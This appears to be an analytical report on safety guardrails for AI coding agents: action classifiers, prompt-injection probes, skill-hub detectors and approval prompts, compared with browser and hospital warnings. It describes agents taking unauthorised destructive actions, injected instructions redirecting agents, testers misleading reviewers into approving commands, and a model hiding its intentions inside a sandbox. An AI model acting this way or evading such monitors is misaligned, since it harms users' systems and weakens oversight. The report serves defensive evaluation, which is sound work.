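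Ji and colleagues say that their miss rate is not comparable to Anthropic's 17%, and the tests differ in important ways. Anthropic's false positive rate comes from ordinary programming, where few harmless commands resemble a dangerous one. Its miss rate comes from real accidents that somebody noticed. In the stress test, authorised and unauthorised targets were side by side with similar names, and the classifier didn't receive the tool outputs that would have shown who owned them. The stress test also used only one agent model and ran each request once. Neither pair of figures predicts what another company would see. A company whose agents mostly write code probably resembles Anthropic's employees more closely, while one whose agents manage shared servers has more reason to worry about the stress test results.

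The classifier also missed more unauthorised actions when the request named a single target (94.4%) than when it described a broad group (77.6%), although the mix of tasks accounts for some of the difference. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts more to the size of an operation than to whether the user authorised its target.

Auto mode blocked 34.8% of authorised actions on high-impact systems, compared with 9.2% on low-impact ones, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% on low-impact systems to 74.7% on high-impact ones. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in such cases instead of denying the action. That would make the false positives less disruptive, but it would prevent harm only if the person confirming could tell the targets apart.

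The overall benefit was small. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on, compared with 38 when it could run anything without permission.

### Giving the classifier more information

Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the information it lacked, such as whether a code repository is public and whether the user has unsaved work that a command would discard. Adding this context was its main response to a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and sent Anthropic a set that had got past auto mode.

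Context such as a command's destination could reduce both false positives and false negatives. A command that sends code to a team's private repository may look the same as one that makes it public. Without that information, a classifier has to allow both or block both.

Apollo then tested the new version of auto mode on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over all the attacks, including the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence, because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the shared ones.

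Anthropic published these results itself. It didn't give the number of attacks or the false positive rate after the change, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from blocking more of everything. Anthropic also cautions that the 7% applies to deliberately malicious test cases and is not an estimate for real traffic.

### The same approach in chat

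Anthropic uses a two-stage design for conversations as well. Its Constitutional Classifiers protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, mainly those against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples from a set of written rules, called a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

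*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor that Anthropic announced in January 2026. Its first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the chat model already produces internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the conversation to a separate language model trained as a classifier, then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score slightly more weight.

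Anthropic ran this system for a month on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so about 1 in 110 escalated conversations ended in a flag. Anthropic estimated the extra computation at about 1% for another model, Claude Opus 4.

Two design choices help keep false positives low. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, or pieces of words, so that one unusually high score doesn't cause a whole answer to be flagged. The probe and the classifier also use different evidence. On jailbreak attempts, their scores agreed less than those of two text classifiers did, so each has a better chance of correcting the other's mistakes. Claude Code's two passes use the same text, so the second can reason for longer but has no new information.

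The new design appears to account for much less than the full 87% drop that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In a table by Cunningham and colleagues, their own implementation of the older system refused 0.073% of production queries, so the final system's 0.05% was a reduction of about a third. An intermediate two-stage version without a probe refused fewer queries than the final system, at 0.036%. Differences in traffic, models and thresholds may explain the rest of the 87% drop. For the earlier systems, the researchers chose thresholds that would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so those systems' refusal rates depended partly on that choice.

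The clearest gain was that the final system used 3.5% as much extra computing as the older one. It may also be harder to break. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. But with only one found, the true rate could be as high as about 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the older system's 0.019.

The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, including any harmful ones. It is therefore also not a false positive rate, although Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Suppose 20 queries in 100,000 are harmful and the system catches them all. Of its 50 flags, 30 are wrong, so the false positive rate is 0.03% and the precision is 40%. If none of the queries are harmful, all 50 flags are wrong. When harmful queries are rare, the refusal rate is thus an upper limit on the false positive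 rate, but the precision could be anything. The test was also a shadow deployment, or log-only mode, so it couldn't show how users would have reacted to refusals.

### Where false positives come from

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, looked for the causes of false positives in another setting. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load to perform a particular task, and public skill hubs use detectors to screen the skills that people upload. The researchers tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills and sorted 2,790 findings that had contributed to wrongful blocks. The most common causes were:

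| What the detector reacted to | Share of findings | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local settings | 36% | A phone-call skill sends its access key to the service that issued it |
| Code that an attacker might exploit | 19% | A detector mistakes an ordinary function declaration for dynamic code execution |
| A mismatch between description and behaviour | 12% | A detector reports a permission as undeclared when the skill does declare it |
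| Wording that resembles a prompt injection | 10% | An instruction tells the agent to start the next phase without asking |
| Installing software or running remote code | 9% | A skill uses a developer tool's official installation command |
| Content the detector couldn't fully inspect | 6% | The skill's code is missing or inaccessible |

In most of these cases, the detector flagged something that malicious skills do without adequately checking whether this skill had a good reason to do it. Claude Code's classifier has to make the same check when it determines whether a user authorised a deletion.

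False positives may be very common on real hubs. NVIDIA's skillspector recommended against installing 45.8% of the roughly 85,000 skills that researchers examined on a hub called ClawHub. The researchers cite an earlier survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. If ClawHub had a similar share, at most about 1 in 290 of the flagged skills would be malicious.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained specifically as guards can miss many unsafe actions or flag many safe ones. Its results on TS-Bench-Dojo, a test of individual agent actions, imply that about 29% of the actions were unsafe. Qwen3-Guard, a general safety classifier, caught none of them, yet its accuracy was about 71% because most actions were safe. The scores for AgentDoG, a guard built for agents, imply that it caught nearly every unsafe action but flagged about 65% of the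 safe ones.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to training data, which rarely shows a safe and an unsafe action in the same situation. A guard trained on such data may learn to treat a particular tool as a sign of danger. For their own guard, StepGuard, they generated sessions that were identical up to a risky step, where the agent either took the dangerous action or avoided it. They also added harmless sessions that used the same tools.

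After initial training on this data, StepGuard still flagged too many safe actions. The researchers then gave more weight to whichever group, safe or unsafe, the model was judging less accurately. This reduced the accuracy gap between the groups to 8 percentage points, from 13 with the standard version of the same training method. Agents guarded by the rebalanced model completed up to 6.7 percentage points more of their tasks, while attacks succeeded 0.3 points more often. Compared with having no guard, StepGuard reduced the average attack success rate on two test suites by 77.3% and task completion by 2.8 points. These are the developers' own results.

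Having a language model review the flags can also lower false positives, if the model can dismiss them. Cisco's skill-scanner uses a language model that can add to the findings of its fixed rules but can't remove any. Adding the model raised the false positive rate from 12.0% to between 16.6% and 17.8%, although the detector also caught far more malicious skills. In skillspector, the language model adds findings and then reviews all of them. This lowered the false positive rate from 17.3% to 7.0% with one model and to 10.3% with another, but with GPT-5.4 the rate rose to 22.2% because the model added more false findings than it removed.

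A review step that can dismiss false alarms can also dismiss real threats. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which reviews its own findings, produced 412 misses across three language models. In 324 of those misses, it had found the threat and then dismissed it as harmless or outside its scope. Claude Code's second pass seems to fail in a similar way when it detects a dangerous command but accepts weak evidence of consent.

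Yang and colleagues used their analysis to rewrite the prompts of skill-vetter, one of the stronger detectors. The new prompts improved its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious skills caught, in eight of nine test settings. Some errors therefore come from the prompts, which an operator can correct without training a new model.

### Whether fixed rules avoid the problem

A deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer to the same input, might seem to offer a way out. Among the skill detectors, four could run on rules alone:

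| Detector, using only rules | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | 0% | 92.6% |
| skill-scanner | 12.0% | 63.9% |
| skillspector | 17.3% | 48.0% |
| skillscan-security | 50.4% | 14.9% |

The detectors that missed less also raised more false alarms. None performed nearly as well as skill-vetter, which had a false positive rate of 6.3% and a miss rate of 7.0% when it used the Qwen3.6 language model. Rules that search for suspicious words do badly because those words also appear in harmless text, and because attackers can phrase malicious instructions in ordinary language that no rule covers.

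Rules work much better when the relevant facts are in a database. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* examines what happens when a record changes between an agent reading it and acting on it. Suppose an agent reads that a copy of some data has passed validation and decides to release it. Before the release, another program might add an irrelevant audit note or make an important change, such as recording that validation has now failed.

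The researchers compared three automatic checks that run at the moment of the change, using 1,600 harmless changes for each. The first check blocked an action if anything in the system had changed, and it stopped all 1,600. The second looked only for a new version of the relevant record and blocked 80%. The third and most precise check tested the conditions for a safe release, such as whether validation still stood, and blocked none. All three prevented every unsafe action covered by the conditions the researchers had written down.

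The precise check depends entirely on that list of conditions. When the researchers introduced five hazards that the list didn't cover, the check missed all five. In a simulation with models that always acted, removing only the condition about policy approval led to unsafe changes in about 8% of decisions.

The source of the facts a check uses also matters. One variant of the record check used the version number the agent supplied instead of the one the software had stored. It allowed unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions, because the agent sometimes gave a number that happened to match the updated record.

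A rule produces false positives when its condition covers safe actions, and misses dangerous actions that its condition leaves out. People can write an accurate condition when they can state in advance what makes an action safe and software can check it. In the stress test of auto mode, for example, a fixed rule about tickets, owners and systems determined the correct answers, so a guardrail with access to those facts could have applied much the same rule directly. But when a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", a rule can't check which branches the user meant, because no database records that.

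## Warnings shown to people

If a guardrail can't determine which branches the user wants deleted, it could ask the user to approve the command. This protects the branches only if the user reads the question and refuses when the command is wrong. Claude Code's manual mode asks before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic has measured how often people refuse dangerous commands in that mode.

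### One dangerous command among routine prompts

For a study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

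The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
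| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also gives a rough idea of how well people and the classifier would work together. If a person had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If auto mode had shown testers an ordinary prompt for each command it flagged, instead of blocking it, 800 of the 937 flagged commands would have gone ahead. A prompt that explained why the classifier had flagged the command might have stopped more of them, but the study didn't include one.

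The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Under the illustrative costs used earlier, a warning must avert more than about 10% of harms to ever be the best response, so a prompt that stops 5% wouldn't be worth showing. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but there may be others. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

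Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that performed better in it. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped it. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected or auto mode blocked in these sessions, so the study compares only the dangerous commands that got through. Most importantly for warning design, the dangerous command arrived in a routine approval request, after many harmless requests that looked the same. The result is good evidence about routine approval, but weak evidence about a rare warning that a classifier has found something wrong.

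### What users approve in their own work

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an attentive user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. Many of those users presumably just wanted the job done differently, so the figure doesn't measure how often people catch danger. But it does suggest that people will read and push back when the agent asks about something they have an opinion on. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less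 to go on than a plan or a preview of edits does.

Many users arrange to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. It doesn't say whether these are percentages of all users or of those with a rule. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

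Security researchers call this loss of attention "approval fatigue", and it can lead users to switch off the safeguard altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. An unnecessary prompt takes only a few seconds to dismiss, but it does more harm by making the user more likely to switch off the prompts that matter.

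Users may approve many of an agent's actions without trusting it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that learns what to allow from a user's past clicks could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as real permission. Users who turn on automatic approval may also still be watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users more often turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent.

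### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, 0 meant something fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

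Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the pipeline flagged each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 2,625 of the auto mode ones. Each mode would then have had 63 sessions with serious unrequested harm, making them equally safe. Flagging auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often would therefore explain the whole difference. This could happen if the pipeline flagged sessions for dangerous commands even when auto mode had blocked them. Anthropic notes that the gap held at every severity level, but extra harmless sessions in the auto mode group would also lower its percentage at every level.

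Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so anyone who followed this advice put their riskiest work in the manual group. If serious harm is possible only where the agent can reach production systems, manual sessions would need to involve such systems about 2.6 times as often to explain the gap, which is plausible. Broad allow rules also complicate the comparison, because they may have let some harmful commands run without a prompt in nominally manual sessions. That would be a failure of manual mode as people use it, but not of the prompt itself.

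Selection could also make auto mode look worse than it is. It lets the agent work for longer without interruption, which gives each session more opportunities for harm, so a comparison per command might favour auto mode more strongly. Anthropic gives no session counts either. A difference of 6 against 2 could easily be chance with 100 sessions in each group, but 63 against 24 would be unlikely to be chance with 1,000 in each. Selection might explain all of the gap or very little of it. The tester study is better evidence that the classifier catches more than routine approval does, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

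### Warnings in web browsers

Browsers interrupt people only when something seems wrong, which makes their warnings a closer match for a classifier's flag than a routine permission prompt is. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it, covering more than 25 million warnings. They measured how often people clicked through a warning to the page behind it:

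| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be phishing for passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify a secure connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded at least three-quarters of the malware and phishing warnings in both browsers, far more than the testers heeded in Anthropic's study. Nearly all of those warnings were correct. An SSL warning can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but a badly configured server triggers the same warning. An earlier study found such errors on 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites. It makes sense for users to be more sceptical of a warning that is often wrong. Browsers also let users bypass SSL warnings because of these false positives. When a browser is certain of an attack, it shows an error page that the user can't get past.

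The gap between the two browsers' SSL warnings has several possible causes. Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. The same decisions would produce a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked access to some important sites with SSL errors, so its figures exclude the warnings that people would probably have taken most seriously.

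In Chrome, people paid the least attention to the most common error. Warnings about a certificate from an untrusted issuer made up 56% of the total, and users clicked through 81.8% of them. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4%. Users also clicked through the untrusted-issuer warning faster. This is consistent with warning fatigue, but the errors differ in other ways too. For example, an expired certificate may surprise someone who has used the site before.

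Requiring more clicks to bypass a warning didn't clearly deter people. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. In Firefox's three-click SSL warning, 84% of people who made the first two clicks also made the third. Putting extra explanation behind a button didn't clearly help either, since people clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of SSL warnings.

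Technical skill may not help either. Akhawe and Felt treated Linux use as a rough sign of skill, and Linux users clicked through 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, compared with 7.1% for Windows users. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warning, so the evidence is mixed, but it gives no reason to assume programmers will be more careful than others.

The browser research is also a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's 13.6%. Two laboratory studies of a slightly older Firefox SSL warning found click-through rates of 55% to 80%, well above the 33% in the field. In one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers could have felt the same way, and people protecting their own projects might reject more. The 97% approval rate in real use doesn't show whether they do, because nobody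 knows how many of those prompts were dangerous.

The design of a warning can change people's behaviour considerably. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google rewrote Chrome's SSL warning without technical terms, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". After the release, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%. The researchers had mainly hoped that people would understand the warning, but in a survey with 7,537 responses, comprehension was low for both their text and other browsers' texts.

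People can follow a warning about a website without understanding it. This is useful when the warning is right, but a mistaken warning turns them away from a harmless site. Similarly, a strongly worded warning in a coding agent might persuade users to reject commands they need. An operator who measures only the dangerous commands that users reject would then overestimate the warning's benefit.

### A drug alert that was hard to override

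Hospitals have tested warnings that are almost blocks. Clinicians ignore many of the drug-interaction warnings in ordering software, especially those that seem unimportant, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. The trial it summarises, which Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen warfarin's effect.

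Researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to usual practice or to a "nearly hard stop" alert, which essentially prevented them from prescribing two particular drugs together. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports that this happened after 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group.

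The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. None of them were harmed, but the delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

The hard-stop group had 194 alerts, so the alert led to about 85 additional desirable responses compared with usual practice, or roughly 21 for each of the four patients whose treatment it delayed. This ratio may overstate the alert's benefit, because most of the 85 patients might have taken both drugs without serious bleeding, while all four delays affected people who needed treatment. The trial measured prescribing, not bleeding, so it can't show whether the alert did more good than harm overall.

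For agent guardrails, the trial is evidence that a forceful intervention can change behaviour much more than an ordinary alert. It also shows how a measure such as "commands stopped" can improve while some people lose something they needed. A three-day delay is usually acceptable for a code change, but not for a command to restore a failed hospital system.

### Informing people about unapproved agents

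Employers also have to choose between warning and blocking when staff install unapproved AI agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents Agent Detector, a program that scans Windows laptops every hour for signs of such agents. It never blocks them. If it finds an unapproved agent with enough confidence, it opens a window that lists the tools it found and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box before the window's only button works, and the program records the acknowledgement.

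Canale and Soulis argue that if a company blocks agents it can barely see, employees will use them on personal devices or web pages instead, where the company can't see them at all. They also expect most employees to be acting in good faith, so these employees may only need to learn that a policy exists, which tools it allows and whom to ask. Companies that want to block agents already have tools that can stop a program from running or cut off a website, and the detector can supply those tools with evidence.

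Some evidence supports the worry about hidden use. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. But many employees hid their use even without a universal ban, so these figures don't show how much more secrecy blocking would cause. Canale and Soulis tested detection, not whether the notice changes what employees do, and they leave a field study for later.

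The notice returns after every hourly scan while the unapproved agent remains, even if the user has already acknowledged it, so someone who keeps the agent for a week could see it dozens of times. Based on the browser research, this repetition would probably weaken the notice. Canale and Soulis accept that the repetition has a drawback and suggest that companies may want to show the notice less often after the first acknowledgement. They also point out that the record proves only that a program running under the user's account sent the acknowledgement, not that the user read the notice.

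The argument for warning people instead of blocking them is strongest for ongoing behaviour, because an employee who reads a warning today can still switch to an approved tool tomorrow. It is much weaker for a single irreversible action, such as a deletion. Permission prompts, like blocks, can lead people to bypass checks. Anthropic says that Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

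### When a warning to a person works

Warnings have to be rare, and an operator can estimate how often they will appear before turning them on. Claude Code's classifier has a false positive rate of 8.5% on its first pass and 0.4% when both passes must flag a call. If a warning required both flags, a user would see the fiftieth false warning after about 12,500 harmless calls. With the first pass alone, the fiftieth would come after about 590 calls, and with a prompt for every call, it would come after 50. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* identifies this kind of screening, which interrupts the user only for risky actions, as the only approach claimed to offer both little fatigue and high security.

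A warning also has to be right often enough that people keep believing it. In the earlier example with one dangerous call in 1,000, five in six of the full classifier's flags were false, and users might learn to treat such warnings like Chrome's SSL warnings instead of its malware warnings. An operator could warn only about the kinds of action where the classifier is most precise, and log or block the rest according to the harm they could do.

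The person needs to see what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative prompts in 31 of its 290 reports. One was a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. For the old branches, a useful warning would state how many branches the command deletes, that they are on the shared server, and whether colleagues have worked on them recently. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action. That information should appear in the warning itself, since browser users almost never opened the links to further details.

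Even a clear warning is of little use to someone who can't judge it, such as a user who doesn't know that a computing job belongs to a colleague. In that case, the warning should go to the colleague or whoever runs the shared system, if the work can wait for an answer.

The action must also stay on hold until the person decides, and refusing must leave them a reasonable way to continue. A browser does this by stopping the connection and offering a button that leads back to a safe page. An agent could offer to delete only the local branches. When an agent runs overnight, only the agent itself could respond to a warning immediately.

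## Warnings and denials returned to the agent

When no user is present, a guardrail can still return its flag to the agent as text. This is usually a warning if the guardrail flagged something the agent has just read, and the agent carries on. If the guardrail flagged an action the agent is about to take, it usually returns a denial, and the agent has to find another way or stop.

### Warnings about what the agent reads

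Claude Code's injection probe is a detector that screens tool results. When it flags something, the agent still receives the whole result, with a caution attached. Anthropic could have had the suspect text removed, but there are good reasons to prefer a warning at this point.

A web page containing an injected instruction does damage only if the agent acts on that instruction, and Claude Code reviews most risky actions separately, with a classifier that never receives tool results. Anthropic says a successful attack therefore has to evade the probe, take control of the agent, and then produce an action that the classifier rates as safe and in line with the user's request.

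Removing content can also ruin a harmless task. A programmer might ask an agent to summarise research on prompt injection, which is full of example attacks that the probe may well flag. If the probe adds a warning and leaves the content in place, the agent can still write the summary.

The cost rule from earlier shows how much the second check matters. Suppose removing a harmless page does 10 units of harm, a successful injection does 1,000, a warning does 0.01, and a warning averts half of the attacks. Warning is then better than removal if a flagged page has less than about a 2% chance of being malicious. If a later classifier stops nine in ten of the resulting actions, the expected harm from an injection falls to 100, and the threshold rises to about 17%. These values are invented, but a better check on actions always weakens the case for removing what the agent reads.

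The main weakness of a warning is that it relies on the agent, which is also the attacker's target. The agent reads the warning and the injected instruction together, and nothing forces it to follow the warning. The later check also covers only tool calls, and some attacks don't need one, such as an injection that makes the agent give a customer false information. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail that checks only tool calls. Attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes, compared with 41.0% without the guardrail.

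Claude Code also uses a warning when an agent hands part of its job to a subagent, a separate agent that does the work and reports back. The classifier can deny the task before the subagent starts. This is the best time to deny it, because the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message once the subagent is running, and everything in that instruction then looks authorised. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. If the classifier flags something, the software adds a warning to the results before returning them to the main agent.

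Once a subagent has finished, a denial can't undo its actions. Discarding its results would lose the useful work and might leave the main agent unaware of what had changed. Suppose a subagent is looking for old branches that are safe to delete, and a malicious file tells it to include an active one in its list. A warning gives the main agent a reason to check the list, and the classifier still reviews any delete command that follows.

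### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to measure how often prompt injections succeed against coding agents. According to Anthropic, the testers wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had no access to and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

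This result provides very little evidence about the warning, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks off and no additional safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%. If each of the three models faced 720 attempts, that is about 2 successes in 2,160, compared with none in auto mode. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be a one in four chance that both successes occurred in the unprotected runs.

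Auto mode also combines the probe with the action classifier, so even a large difference wouldn't show which of them caused it. To isolate the warning's effect, a tester would need to run attacks that often succeed against an unprotected model, with the probe on and the classifier off. Neither of Anthropic's posts on auto mode reports such a test or gives the probe's false positive and miss rates.

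The finding of zero successes in 720 attempts is also uncertain because the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If each scenario counts once, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still work. Trajectory Labs also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who tuned them against the newer models, or against auto mode itself, might do better.

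The test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, because attacks on it succeeded more often. When Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 137 of 720 attacks succeeded (19.03%). With Auto-review, in which a second agent approves or denies risky actions, 42 of 720 succeeded (5.83%), a reduction of about 69%. This is evidence about denials, not warnings, and a competitor paid for the test. The testers also used their own browser tools, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

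### Denials that let the agent continue

A denial from Claude Code's classifier doesn't end the session, which Anthropic says makes false positives tolerable. Long jobs are likely to trigger at least one false positive, so a classifier that ended the session each time would be useless for them.

Claude Code limits the agent's retries by intervening after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Under the current rules, an unattended run that reaches the limit continues without the denied action. The user may then return to a job that is finished except for one step, which is usually better than a job that stopped partway, provided that the later steps didn't depend on the missing one.

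OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual page for the Codex feature, describes a slightly different limit. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten denials within the last 50 reviews. In a long session, this works very differently from Anthropic's limit of twenty in total. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty denials after about 5,000 reviewed calls, but would almost never get ten within 50. If the reviewer denied every tenth request, Anthropic's rule would stop the agent after about 200 requests, while OpenAI's would let it continue indefinitely. A limit on the total is therefore better at catching an agent whose denials are spread over a long session, but it also interrupts more long jobs.

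Codex also distinguishes a denial from a review that timed out, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Without that message, the agent could abandon a harmless action just because a server was slow. If the user disagrees with a denial, they can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer considers the approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

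Few companies have reported how often denials occur in ordinary work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on the website for Anthropic's Claude, reports that Gusto's team analyzed its transcripts since mid-May 2026 and found denials in roughly 10% of sessions. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier has a real effect without holding up legitimate tasks.

The figure doesn't establish either point. If the false positive rate is 0.4% and errors are independent, 10% of sessions with about 26 reviewed calls each would contain a false denial, even if no agent proposed anything dangerous. Gusto would have to check how many denials were correct and how many tasks the agents still finished. One of its engineers says that when the classifier stopped him, the denial included a reason and correctly flagged that the agent had drifted from his request. This is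 encouraging, but it's one user's account in a promotional article.

### What OpenAI found with Auto-review

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied 7 of the 720 it examined. The agent continued by a safer route after 4 of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

Trębacz and colleagues say that, inside OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. They don't explain how they decided that a solution was acceptable, or how many of the denials were correct in the first place. They do give results from several tests of the reviewer:

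| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests from March 2026 that users had approved | Share the reviewer also approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Share denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections in three categories | Share denied | 99.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections in all categories | Share denied | 90.2% |

The 99.1% approval rate is more useful than the snapshot for estimating false positives because it covers requests that a person had accepted. The reviewer denied the other 0.9%. Some of those denials were probably right, since people readily approve routine prompts, so the false positive rate may be below 0.9%.

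The higher injection result covers attempts to run remote code, expose secrets or upload data. The lower one adds categories such as destructive deletion and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, part of the 9.8% miss rate reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful. The 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions looks better than the 17% for Claude Code's classifier, but OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real accidents.

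Auto-review prevented about 69% of the successful attacks in the Trajectory Labs test, much worse than its 99.3% on synthetic injections. The Trajectory Labs attacks may have been harder to recognise, or may have worked through actions that never reached the reviewer.

OpenAI acknowledges this limit. In the snapshot, the reviewer never examined the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. A model hiding its intentions could act there or make a request that looked harmless. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees.

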